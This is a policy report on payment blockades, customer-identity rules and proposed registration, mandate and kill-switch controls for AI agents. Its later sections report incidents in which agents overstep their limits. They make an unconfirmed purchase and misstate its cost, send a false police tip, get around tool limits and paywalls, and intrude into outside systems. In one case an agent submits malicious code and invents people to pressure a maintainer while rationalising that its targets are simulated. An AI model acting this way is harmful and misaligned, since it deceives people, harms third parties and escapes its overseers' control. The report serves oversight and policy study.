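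Backpage responded by making its adult advertisements free, which kept the advertisers but lost the income. Dart's office told journalists that the site could not survive this for long. Dart also asked the FBI and the postal service's inspector general to investigate other ways of paying for the advertisements.

Backpage stayed open despite the blockade until federal authorities seized it in April 2018. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. He admitted that Backpage had disguised card payments as purchases on other websites, moved money through accounts in the names of seemingly unconnected companies, and used cryptocurrency. The blockade had pushed the site toward payment methods that were harder to trace.

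### Pornhub changes its rules

In December 2020, a column in *The New York Times* led the card networks to act against Pornhub, a pornographic video site. The columnist, Nicholas Kristof, accused the site of hosting videos of rape and of children. Within a week, Mastercard had terminated the use of its cards on the site and Visa had suspended it, the Associated Press (2020) reported. Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content, and it ordered the financial institutions that connected Pornhub to its network to stop accepting its cards there. PayPal had already stopped serving Pornhub in 2019.

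Pornhub responded to the pressure while the card networks were still investigating, announcing that it would verify uploaders' identities and stop users from downloading videos, according to Engadget's *Mastercard and Visa cut off payments to Pornhub* (2020). Days after the networks cut it off, it removed all videos from unverified users, which made up most of its library. The victims had been asking for changes like these for years, and a court was unlikely to have ordered them so quickly.

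The blockade did not cut off all of Pornhub's income. The site could no longer sell premium subscriptions by Visa or Mastercard, but it still earned advertising revenue from its free videos. In August 2022, Mastercard said a court ruling had made it aware of advertising revenue that appeared to provide Pornhub with indirect funding, and announced a further step to enforce its decision. By then Mastercard had been blocking this well-known site for 20 months and had apparently missed one of its main sources of income.

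### Steam, itch.io and the missing decision-maker

Something similar happened in July 2025 to Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and itch.io, a much smaller one that independent developers favour. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving the two platforms because they sold games depicting rape and incest.

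Within days, Valve, which owns Steam, had banned content that might violate the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. Itch.io went further and hid everything tagged as adult from its search pages while it reviewed the material. Many of the affected creators had made nothing like the games in the letter. Itch.io said it had acted suddenly because it had to protect its ability to process payments. A week later, it began listing free adult games again because they required no card payments.

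Many players then phoned Visa and Mastercard to complain, and it became hard to establish who had made the decisions. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with Valve's processors and their banks, which had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage the brand. Each firm could say it was following someone else's policy. Developers whose games had disappeared had contracts with Steam or itch.io, but not with Mastercard, whose rule the processors had cited.

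The networks never had to carry out a blockade, because the threat of losing card payments persuaded both shops to remove games themselves. Itch.io's broad removal shows how such a threat can affect more games than the processor objects to. A shop that doesn't know exactly what its processor objects to will tend to remove too much, because each extra removal loses it a little revenue, while removing too little could lose it everything.

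### What officials may ask of a bank

Unlike the sheriff in the Backpage ruling, who had no power over the firms he wrote to, bank regulators can examine a bank, fine it or restrict its business. In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that handled money for merchants it suspected of fraud. Around the same time, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, circulated lists of merchant types it associated with higher risk. These included payday lenders and ammunition sellers, many of them operating lawfully. The FDIC withdrew the lists in 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over.

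The operation's defenders could point out that fraudulent merchants need a bank to collect from their victims, and that a bank which ignores a flood of disputed payments shares the blame. Payday lenders sued regulators, arguing that the agencies had pressured banks into dropping a lawful industry. Some commentators took the Backpage ruling as a sign that the lenders had a strong case. Credit Slips' *How Backpage Is Different from Choke Point* (2015) disputed this, arguing that Posner had assumed facts not in the record and that the cases differed greatly even if he was right. One obvious difference is that a loan is not speech. The lenders relied on the constitutional right to due process, which broadly requires fair procedures before the government takes something away.

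In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun rights, accused Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, of using her power over financial firms to punish its speech. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Vullo had urged banks and insurers to consider the risk to their reputations of dealing with the NRA. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered the insurance market Lloyd's leniency over unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and enforce the law against it, but they may not coerce others into punishing it for its views.

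The NRA has had little practical benefit from its victory. In July 2025, seven years after Vullo's letters, an appeals court ruled that she was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

These rulings leave room for many financial controls on AI agents. A regulator who asked banks to suspend an agent that was stealing passwords would not be punishing anyone's views. A free-speech objection would be stronger if the agent published political articles and an official disliked them. Neither ruling restrains a card network that acts on its own initiative, as Mastercard did with Pornhub.

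### Speed without a hearing

Supporters of financial controls can take encouragement from these cases. Visa and Mastercard did in days what legislators, prosecutors and courts had failed to do or had not tried. Their action against Pornhub probably helped people whose abuse had been shown on the site. Private firms also have some right to choose their customers, and Daly notes that American law may treat a refusal to serve WikiLeaks as the companies' free expression.

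Critics see the same speed as evidence of power without due process. No one had to prove that WikiLeaks had broken a law, or hear its side, before its income disappeared. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called the blockade an "end run around the First Amendment". The EFF, an American digital-rights group, told the appeals court that Dart's campaign amounted to informal government censorship. Daly explains that such a campaign is hard to challenge because constitutional rights to free expression mainly bind governments. An official who privately encourages a company to act can therefore obtain a result that would be unlawful if the government ordered it openly.

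In October 2026, the Luxembourg newspaper Tageblatt reported that President Trump was using other countries' dependence on American companies to exert power, through measures ranging from blocked credit cards to closed email accounts. The targets included human rights organisations.

The critics are largely right about WikiLeaks and Backpage, where officials pushed private firms to do what the officials could not lawfully do themselves. But the two readings are compatible, since the blockades were fast partly because nobody had to hold a hearing. A system for suspending AI agents could keep some of that speed by letting a firm freeze payments first, as long as the owner received a reason and a prompt review by someone outside the firm. Preparing emergency powers in advance, as Denton suggests, would give legislators a chance to write those protections down. The card networks' existing rules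 on brand damage would be a poor substitute, because they protect the network's reputation and do little to address the danger a customer poses.

### Would a blockade hurt an AI agent?

WikiLeaks was easy to blockade because its donors gave to a name they trusted. If it had started again under another name to escape the blockade, most of them would not have found it. An agent that rents servers or buys data doesn't need a trusted name, and a seller may not know or care which agent is paying. If a card network blocks the agent, its owner can supply another card, and the network would then have to recognise that the same agent is using it.

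The websites also depended on many small payers, who tend to give up when a payment becomes inconvenient. Most agents spend a single owner's money. The agent in the earlier example, which used $8 of model access a day, would need $2,920 a year. One determined person can easily send that much by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, whereas WikiLeaks had to persuade thousands of donors to learn a new way to pay. An agent that relies on sales to the public is more exposed. If it sells horoscopes for $3 each by card, losing the card networks could end its business immediately.

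The small number of payment processors is the feature of these blockades that best carries over to AI agents. An agent that pays by card relies on the same few networks as everyone else, and they can refuse its payments if they can identify them. But WikiLeaks' experience with bitcoin in 2011 probably understates how well an agent could manage without card networks. Very few businesses accepted bitcoin then, and its price was volatile. An agent can now hold stablecoins and use them to pay some online services directly, although many sellers still take only cards or bank transfers.

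A blockade may therefore affect the companies that agents depend on more than the agents themselves. A hosting company or a marketplace for agents is well known and has thousands of small customers, but only a few ways to accept payment. If the card networks required such companies to refuse any agent without a registered owner, most would probably comply, as Steam and itch.io did. The networks would not need to find any agents, but the requirement would give each company a strong reason to turn away any customer whose software looked unusual, including many who had done nothing wrong.

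## Extending customer checks to AI agents

A hosting company can turn away agents without a registered owner only if someone keeps a register and has decided what each entry must contain. Banks' existing customer checks already cover some cases. When an agent enters its user's card number on a shop's website, for example, the bank's customer is still the cardholder. The checks are harder to apply when the software itself applies for an account or makes a payment that no human specifically chose.

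### Who the customer is when software applies

FinCEN's regulations define a "person" as an individual, a corporation, a partnership, a trust or another listed body, including "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposed rule for companies that issue stablecoins, defines a customer as a person who opens a new account. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be the customer.

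Under the proposal, whoever opens an account for a child, or for a civic club that is not a legal person, becomes the customer. A firm could treat agents the same way, with the owner as the customer. But an agent that has its owner's name, address and taxpayer number could apply without telling anyone, and the firm would then hold accurate details of a customer who does not know the account exists. This resembles identity theft, although the owner gave the agent those details willingly.

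Payments that nobody specifically chose raise a different problem. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note from April (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), reports that most payment laws require a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. It gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some topic when it comes out, at the best price. The buyer has approved a class of payments in advance, and somebody may later have to decide whether it included a particular payment. If the agent invents a payee and sends the money there, it is hard to tell under existing rules whether the payment was unauthorised or the user was careless, which can determine who bears the loss.

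The bank's file therefore identifies the principal but may not show which agent acted or what it was allowed to do. One company account can serve several agents, and one agent can work for several companies. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, proposes five "know your agent" checks to fill the gap:

- identity: a lasting identifier for the agent, its operator, and the legal person who ultimately stands behind it
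- capability: what the agent can technically do, and with which model and tools
- authority: what it may do, from which accounts or wallets, and up to what limits
- provenance: evidence that connects an action to an instruction, a data source and a version of the model
- recourse: who can pause the agent, withdraw its authority, or dispute and repair what it did

Gong, a researcher at University College London, distinguishes capability from authority because an agent that can sign a payment may have no permission to make it. He does not want agents to become legal persons. The human or company remains responsible under his scheme, and the extra records show how the agent used the authority it received.

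### Identifying the principal and registering the agent

The first duty, identifying the principal, takes little work when an agent uses an account that a bank has already checked. It is harder when a technology company runs one shopping assistant for millions of people. The company operates the agent, but each user is the principal for their own purchases. An investigator who learns only the operator's name still has to ask the company which user was involved, and the company may know that user only by an email address.

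The most prominent industry scheme leaves open whether an agent must be linked to its principal. Ant International (2026), a payments company based in Singapore, announced in September that it had begun working with Mastercard and Visa on ways to recognise each other's agents. Each of the three already had its own protocol. Under the planned framework, every agent would have a link to a validated "operator, cardholder, or business / organization". A link to the operator alone would meet this requirement, but it may not identify the principal.

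The companies also plan shared requirements for certifying an agent's security and behaviour, along with continuous monitoring of its transactions. Each network would keep its own verification process and decide which payments to accept. The companies will pursue the work in Singapore through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank. When they announced the plan, they had agreed only to explore common principles, so a developer could not yet certify an agent once and use it on every network.

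This could ease the fragmentation that Munday described. The companies' stated aims include faster launches and lower integration costs, and all three stand to earn more if agents buy more. A scheme built for these purposes should work well for recognising agents whose owners want them recognised, but be much less useful against owners who avoid recognition.

Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, a sister company of Ant International, summarised the bank's questions as "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" She told a conference in Macau that banks need to know their agents much more than they know their customers, Gordon (2026) reported in *Know your agent*. Her first question is hard to answer for software. If a developer changes an agent's model, instructions and tools but keeps its name, the register still lists what may be a very different agent under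 the same entry. Gong therefore wants checks to continue after approval, because an update can change an agent's behaviour without changing its spending limits. Repeating the full certification at every update would be thorough, but many developers update their agents so often that it would be very expensive.

An open register can also fill with empty entries. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain, along with their services, their reputations and other parties' checks on their work. Gong cites two studies of its early use. One found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them, and the other found that registrations far outpaced operation. A register run by banks or card networks could reject empty entries, but someone would have to pay for the checking.

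### Recording what the agent may do

An agent's authority is easier to write down than its identity. Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets what the user wants, searches for it and proposes a payment. In the second, fixed rules determine whether the payment may go ahead. In the third, settlement, the payment system moves the money and the transfer becomes final. Davidovic and Tourpe separate the layers because a language model can respond differently to the same request, but a payment system has to apply the same rules every time.

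Suppose an office manager signs a digital mandate that lets an agent buy furniture for up to $3,000 per order until the end of the year. The agent proposes 40 chairs at $80 each. The second layer compares the $3,200 total with the mandate and rejects the order. In the IMF model, a rejected proposal may go back to the agent for revision, so the agent proposes 37 chairs for $2,960, which passes. It can then order the other three for $240. Both orders comply with the mandate, but the office still spends the $3,200 that was first rejected. A $3,000 cap on total spending would have blocked the second order.

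The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one way to build the second layer. It attaches a signed mandate to the agent's actions that states who may act, for what purpose and within what limits. The signature lets a payment firm check that nobody has altered the mandate since the user signed it, but not whether the user understood what it allowed.

Davidovic and Tourpe offer the three layers as a design principle, but many payments don't have to follow it. A public blockchain does not check mandates, so an agent that holds the key to an ordinary self-hosted wallet can go straight from the first layer to the third. Programmable wallets can put spending rules between those layers, but only if someone chooses to install them.

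Gong recommends placing the simple rules as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work when the agent misbehaves. A wallet can enforce a spending cap, a time limit or a list of approved recipients, but it cannot assess whether a supplier is suitable or whether a malicious web page tricked the agent into choosing it. For that, he wants software outside the wallet to keep records and refer doubtful cases to a human. He also suggests an "evidence envelope" that would contain the mandate, the budget, the seller's identity, the quote, the payment and the delivery receipt. No common standard for such a record exists yet, so firms that keep good records may still be unable to read each other's.

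The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, has outlined a similar checkpoint. Its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), would require an agent to declare each action and have it authorised and assessed before carrying it out, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). MAS published SAFR in July as an information paper that creates no regulatory duties. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa intend to build on SAFR.

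### Monitoring the agent and withdrawing its authority

Banks' fraud systems look for behaviour that is unusual for a human, and Davidovic and Tourpe warn that these systems work poorly when agents initiate payments. Twenty purchases in a minute at four in the morning would look suspicious on a person's card but may be routine for an agent. If the bank knows the customer is using an agent and has the agent's mandate, it can compare the purchases with the assigned task. It might ignore the hour but question why an agent assigned to book train tickets is renting servers.

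Many agents may also behave alike. If a thousand of them use the same model to decide when to buy, they may respond to a price cut in the same second. A monitoring system could mistake this for a coordinated attack, and the payment system would have to handle the sudden load. The IMF note treats such herding as a risk to payment systems because synchronised payments increase the money that banks need available during the day.

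Asking a human to approve every purchase would remove much of the reason for using an agent. Gong would let an agent make small, pre-approved purchases by itself and refer new recipients, unusual amounts or changes to the wallet's permissions to a person. A severe anomaly would suspend the agent's authority. Waiting for human approval can delay one payment and leave another short of funds.

The last duty is to withdraw the agent's authority when something goes wrong. Davidovic and Tourpe see a strong case for "kill switches", because a payment can be difficult or impossible to reverse once it is final. They prefer to divide limited powers among several parties, because a single central switch could fail or be taken over by an attacker. They also want responses to escalate gradually, such as by lowering an agent's limit before stopping it completely.

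The effect of revocation depends on where the money is held. A card network can cancel an agent's token, and the agent's next card payment will fail. But an agent that holds the key to a crypto wallet can still spend from it after its mandate is cancelled, although a stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens in the wallet. Even when every record is correct and the owner is known, there is still the harder question of whether the owner can stop the agent in time.

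### American rules in motion

As of early December 2026, the main American proposals on customer checks have not been finalized. Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, in 2025. FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed the customer identification rule under it on June 22, 2026, and the comment period ended in August. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects a final rule in 2027, with compliance required 12 months after it is issued, so stablecoin issuers might not have to comply until 2028. FinCEN estimates that the rule would initially cover about 50 issuers.

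American law currently treats stablecoin issuers as money transmitters. They must collect identifying information for transfers above $3,000, but they do not have to run a full customer identification programme as banks do. The proposal would require issuers to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and date of birth (or date of formation, for a company) before opening an account. A post office box or virtual office would not count as an address.

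The proposed rule would not cover people who merely hold a stablecoin. An account requires a formal relationship with the issuer, and FinCEN and the other agencies specify that owning the tokens does not create one. A transfer does not create one either if its only contact with the issuer is through a smart contract, the blockchain program that tracks the tokens. One example the agencies give of activity outside the rule is an individual paying a vendor from a self-hosted wallet, which is also how many AI agents would pay. The proposed definitions of account and customer do not mention AI agents.

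The agencies drew the line there because treating every transfer as a customer relationship would require an issuer to identify users all over the world, and smart contracts do not collect names. The agencies judged this "nearly impossible" to implement and thought it could cripple the industry. A holder who redeems tokens directly with the issuer could become a customer at that point.

Issuers would still have some duties concerning payments by people who are not their customers. In April 2026, the Treasury separately proposed rules on AML and sanctions programmes in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The sanctions controls would cover trading and payments between holders as well as the issuer's direct dealings, according to America's Credit Unions, a trade body. The GENIUS Act also requires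 issuers to have the technology to carry out lawful orders, which could include an order to block an agent's wallet.

Reforms for ordinary banks are also pending. FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed changes to AML programmes in April, and the Federal Reserve followed with its own version in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these as proposals on October 26. Under the proposals, regulators would tell banks to concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities, and supervisors would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures than on technical ones. A bank that considered agents risky could assign more staff to them, while another might reasonably decide that a plumber's ordering software needed no extra attention.

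On November 17, FinCEN proposed three changes to the rules on collecting information about companies' owners. The first would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number. The second would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risks justify it. The third would make permanent the February exception that lets banks skip collecting owners' details again for each new account. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal for giving banks more flexibility.

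None of these three changes concerns software, but the exception would make it easier to give each agent its own account. A company with 20 agents could open 20 accounts without naming its owners each time, and repeating the same names would add little. Separate accounts would help the bank tell the agents apart and suspend one without stopping the rest.

FinCEN has dropped two older plans that would have produced more information about crypto payments. One was a 2020 proposal on self-hosted wallets, which it dropped citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). The other would have required identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and extended the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. American policy has therefore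 become less demanding about self-hosted wallets while companies are building agents that can use them.

### The European rules from 2027

The European Union is moving toward stricter and more uniform checks. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024, will apply directly in all member states from July 10, 2027. As in America, a firm must identify the customer and the customer's beneficial owners. It must also identify anyone who claims to act on the customer's behalf and verify that person's authority.

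That last duty is more relevant to AI agents than anything in the American proposals. European banks already have to check whether an employee who opens a company's account is authorised to represent the company. But the duty assumes that the representative has an identity to verify. If an AI agent applies, the bank will probably have to find the human who authorised it, since the regulation has no separate category for software.

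European firms will also have to refresh their customer information at least every five years, and every year for high-risk customers. This could reveal that a company has changed hands since it first registered an agent. The regulation lets firms use AI in their own checks, but a human must have a meaningful part in any decision to refuse a customer or end the relationship, such as a bank's decision to close the account of an agent's owner.

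The regulation forbids exchanges from keeping anonymous crypto accounts, but people may still use self-hosted wallets. Exchanges must assess and reduce the risk of transfers to and from these wallets. Since December 2024, a separate EU regulation has also required exchanges to assess whether customers own or control any self-hosted wallet to which they send more than €1,000.

### A sub-agent pays a supplier abroad

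For example, a bicycle workshop in Vermont might have two equal owners and an AI purchasing agent. The agent may spend up to $2,000 per order and $5,000 a month on parts from approved suppliers. When the workshop runs low on brake discs, the agent starts a sub-agent to look for cheaper ones abroad. The sub-agent finds a manufacturer in Taiwan that accepts stablecoins, and it creates a self-hosted wallet. The purchasing agent then withdraws $1,800 in stablecoins from the workshop's account at an American exchange and sends them to the new wallet. The sub-agent pays the manufacturer, and the discs arrive a week later.

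The schemes would leave very different records of this purchase:

| Rules or scheme | What they would record | Where the record stops |
|---|---|---|
| Present US rules | The workshop, the withdrawal and the receiving address; the workshop's bank has the owners' names | At the sub-agent's wallet |
| US stablecoin proposal | The exchange, if it buys tokens directly from the issuer | At the exchange |
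| EU rules, if the exchange were European | The workshop, its owners, and whether it controls the new wallet | At the sub-agent's wallet |
| The layered model of Davidovic and Tourpe | The mandate, and whether each payment fits it | At the sub-agent, unless its wallet enforces the mandate |
| The framework of Ant International, Mastercard and Visa | The purchasing agent and its operator, if certified | Where the money leaves the participating networks |
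| The five checks of Gong | Both agents, their authority, the payment and the delivery | At the first party that keeps no records |

An investigator could still find the workshop quite easily. The public ledger links the manufacturer's wallet to the sub-agent's, and the sub-agent's to the exchange, which has identified its customer. The amount is below the $3,000 at which American money transmitters must collect identifying information for a transfer, but the exchange has its own account records. The workshop is traceable mostly because it went through ordinary checks before it had an agent.

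The record of who authorised the purchase breaks off earlier. The purchasing agent only moved money to another wallet, and nobody gave the approved list to the sub-agent, which ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer, a company not on the list. If the discs are defective, the owners may insist that they never authorised the purchase, while the manufacturer can point out that it received the correct payment. The purchasing agent's logs might settle what happened, if the workshop kept them and they include the agent's instructions to the sub-agent.

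A European exchange would have to decide whether the workshop's owners control the wallet. The owners could truthfully say yes, because the workshop's own software holds the key. But there may be no human at the workshop who knows the key or could recover the money if the sub-agent failed. In that case, the exchange's record of a "yes" would be of little use in an emergency.

Spending limits can also fail as agents multiply. If the purchasing agent starts five sub-agents and gives each a copy of its own $5,000 monthly limit, together they can spend $25,000. The limit has to be divided among them, so that $1,800 given to one leaves $3,200 for the purchasing agent and all the others. If the owners cancel the purchasing agent's mandate, every mandate derived from it should expire too, which is possible only if someone has recorded which agent created which.

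Suppose the sub-agent then sells its research on brake suppliers to another company's agent for $300 in stablecoins. If the payment goes to the same wallet, the earlier withdrawal still connects the money to the workshop. If the sub-agent creates a new wallet for its earnings, the money has never passed through an account in the workshop's name. Nobody has lied to a bank, but the sub-agent can spend the $300 without leaving a direct trail to its owners.

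### How far to trust a remote identity check

All these records depend on correctly identifying the human at the start, which banks and exchanges increasingly do remotely. Customers typically photograph an identity document, then take a picture or video of their face for comparison. FATF's horizon scan on AI and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) treats their use against customer checks as a growing risk.

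Synthetic identities combine real and invented details into a person who does not exist. That person cannot notice the fraud and complain, as someone whose face or name has been stolen eventually might. A bank may also find that an applicant's details match other records, because those records already contain the same false details.

Remote checks are still worth doing because they stop careless impostors, and a failed attempt may leave evidence such as a device or a reused photograph. A government-issued electronic identity can be much stronger than a picture of a document, because the firm can verify a digital signature that a convincing image cannot reproduce. The EU regulation accepts electronic identification that meets set security levels. But even electronic identification will not help if a real person knowingly lends their identity to someone else.

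Agents make each mistaken approval more harmful, because one false identity can be used to register any number of them. Suppose a check stops 98% of false applicants. Somebody who keeps trying will need about 50 attempts, on average, to get one identity accepted, and could then register 10,000 agents under it. If each new identity could support only ten agents, registering 10,000 would take 1,000 false identities and about 50,000 attempts, which a firm would be much more likely to notice. This limit might improve security more than raising the detection rate from 98% to 99%, which would only double the number of attempts. Established companies could apply for higher limits after a closer check.

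Shared registers could save work, but they could also spread mistakes. If every network accepted any agent that another had approved, an impostor would only need to deceive the network with the weakest check. Ant International and its partners plan to keep their own verification processes, which reduces this risk but leaves some of the duplicated work they hope to remove.

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who owns an agent at the time of the check. A verified owner can sell the agent the next day, along with its login and wallet key. The register would then lead investigators to someone who had identified themselves truthfully but no longer controlled the agent.

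## When the owner is known but the agent misbehaves

Suppose the register is accurate and the person it names still owns the agent. Whether this makes the agent accountable depends on which of four powers one has in mind:

- finding the human behind the agent
- deterring that human from running it carelessly or maliciously
- stopping a payment
- stopping the agent itself

For example, a travel agency's booking agent might start reserving hotel rooms that no customer wants. A hotel that complains can find the agency through the card the agent used. If the agency expects to pay for unwanted rooms, it has a reason to check the agent's work. The card issuer can decline the next deposit, but the agent can keep making reservations that need no deposit until the agency, its model provider or its hosting company shuts it down.

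In several incidents from 2025 and 2026, the operator knew the agent was its own and did not deny it. These cases show that the power to find the owner may help little with the other three powers.

### The $31 eggs

The journalist in Denton's egg example was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own web browser, in early 2025. In his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged in to his grocery services so that it could compare prices, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, but then went to Instacart, a delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43.

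OpenAI designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and admitted that this safeguard had failed. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, classifies the purchase as unintentional. The card issuer had little reason to decline a small grocery order from its customer's own account. A $20 limit would have blocked this order but allowed an unapproved one for $19. The underlying problem was that the login the agent needed to see prices also let it pay.

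The payment system did help the journalist discover the purchase, because his card app alerted him within minutes while he was away from his computer. The card record was also more accurate than Operator's own report, which gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If the issuer had asked him to approve the purchase in the app, he could have refused it even though OpenAI's own safeguard had failed.

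### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through the department's website. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic was having it make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026), the company had forbidden the model to buy anything, open accounts, log in to websites, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

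The tip went to spam, so homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had transcripts of its model's actions, so it did not need to trace an owner, but it still had to look through them. Most of the cases it disclosed that month came from a transcript review that began in July and first concentrated on cybersecurity tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

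The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around limits on a browsing tool, and reached data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. As Rijo points out, it did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such behaviour occurs.

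Money was directly relevant in only one of these categories, where the agent queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee, so a bank had no payment to refuse. The ban on purchases would not have prevented the false tip either, since sending it was free.

Another incident took Anthropic even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the incident in August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed the set of transcripts that contained this one.

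Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Even an operator with a complete record of an agent's actions may still need a very large search to find the few that matter.

### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

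The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. In July 2026, it was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was standard in its cyber tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

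Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

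The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They could act this quickly because AISI controlled the computers. The weakness was in the three days before the alert, when AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

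Stopping a run did not undo everything the agent had done. One agent had left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

| Incident | Time until the operator noticed | What alerted the operator | Payment involved |
|---|---|---|---|
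| Egg purchase | A few minutes | Card app | $31.43 on a saved card |
| AISI test | Up to three days | Network security monitoring | None reported |
| False police tip | 72 days | Search of past activity | None |
| January intrusion | About seven months | Search of past activity | None reported |

Of the four incidents, the egg purchase was the one its operator noticed fastest, and the only one with a reported payment. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and a card alert is useful only when the owner reads it. Still, these cases suggest that payment records can be very effective for detecting unwanted purchases but miss some of the most worrying things an agent does.

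AISI later ran simulated versions of the original test to investigate why Mythos 5 had acted as it did (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

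These were replications, and AISI's original test had removed safeguards that the public versions have. But the results suggest that an agent may recognise a harm and cause it anyway. The threat of a lawsuit therefore has to work by making the owner limit what the agent can do. AISI (2026) argued in its October follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

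### What liability can add

If victims can find an agent's owner and make the owner pay, the owner has a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a company's agent has a 6% chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage. Monitoring would cost $10,000 a year and reduce the chance to 2%. It would therefore prevent an expected

(6% − 2%) × $500,000 = $20,000

of damage a year, twice what it costs. But if victims could trace the agent to the company only 40% of the time, monitoring would save the company just $8,000 a year in expected compensation. A company that cared only about money would skip it. Making every agent traceable would change that decision without any regulator having to inspect the company.

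This example assumes that the company knows the risk and can pay for the damage, but both assumptions often fail. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It had strong reasons to avoid such an incident, but underestimated how likely one was.

Exposure led the operators to change their practices. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably. Rijo reported that the new tools blocked every case Anthropic had described, although known cases are easier to catch than new ones. AISI began adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Both organisations have reputations to protect, so their response is weak evidence of how an anonymous developer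 would react.

Traceability also gives victims someone to claim against. Chan and colleagues think people would be more willing to deal with an agent if they knew that a person or company was answerable for it, much as identity checks on drivers reassure ride-hailing passengers. Responsibility could be shared among the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work, the company that employs them and an insurer.

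Knowing whom to sue does not guarantee that a claim will succeed. After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI. The company called the suit "completely without merit", according to Hutchinson. Small harms are even harder to compensate. The maintainer in the AISI case may have lost a few hours dealing with the invented people, which would hardly justify hiring a lawyer.

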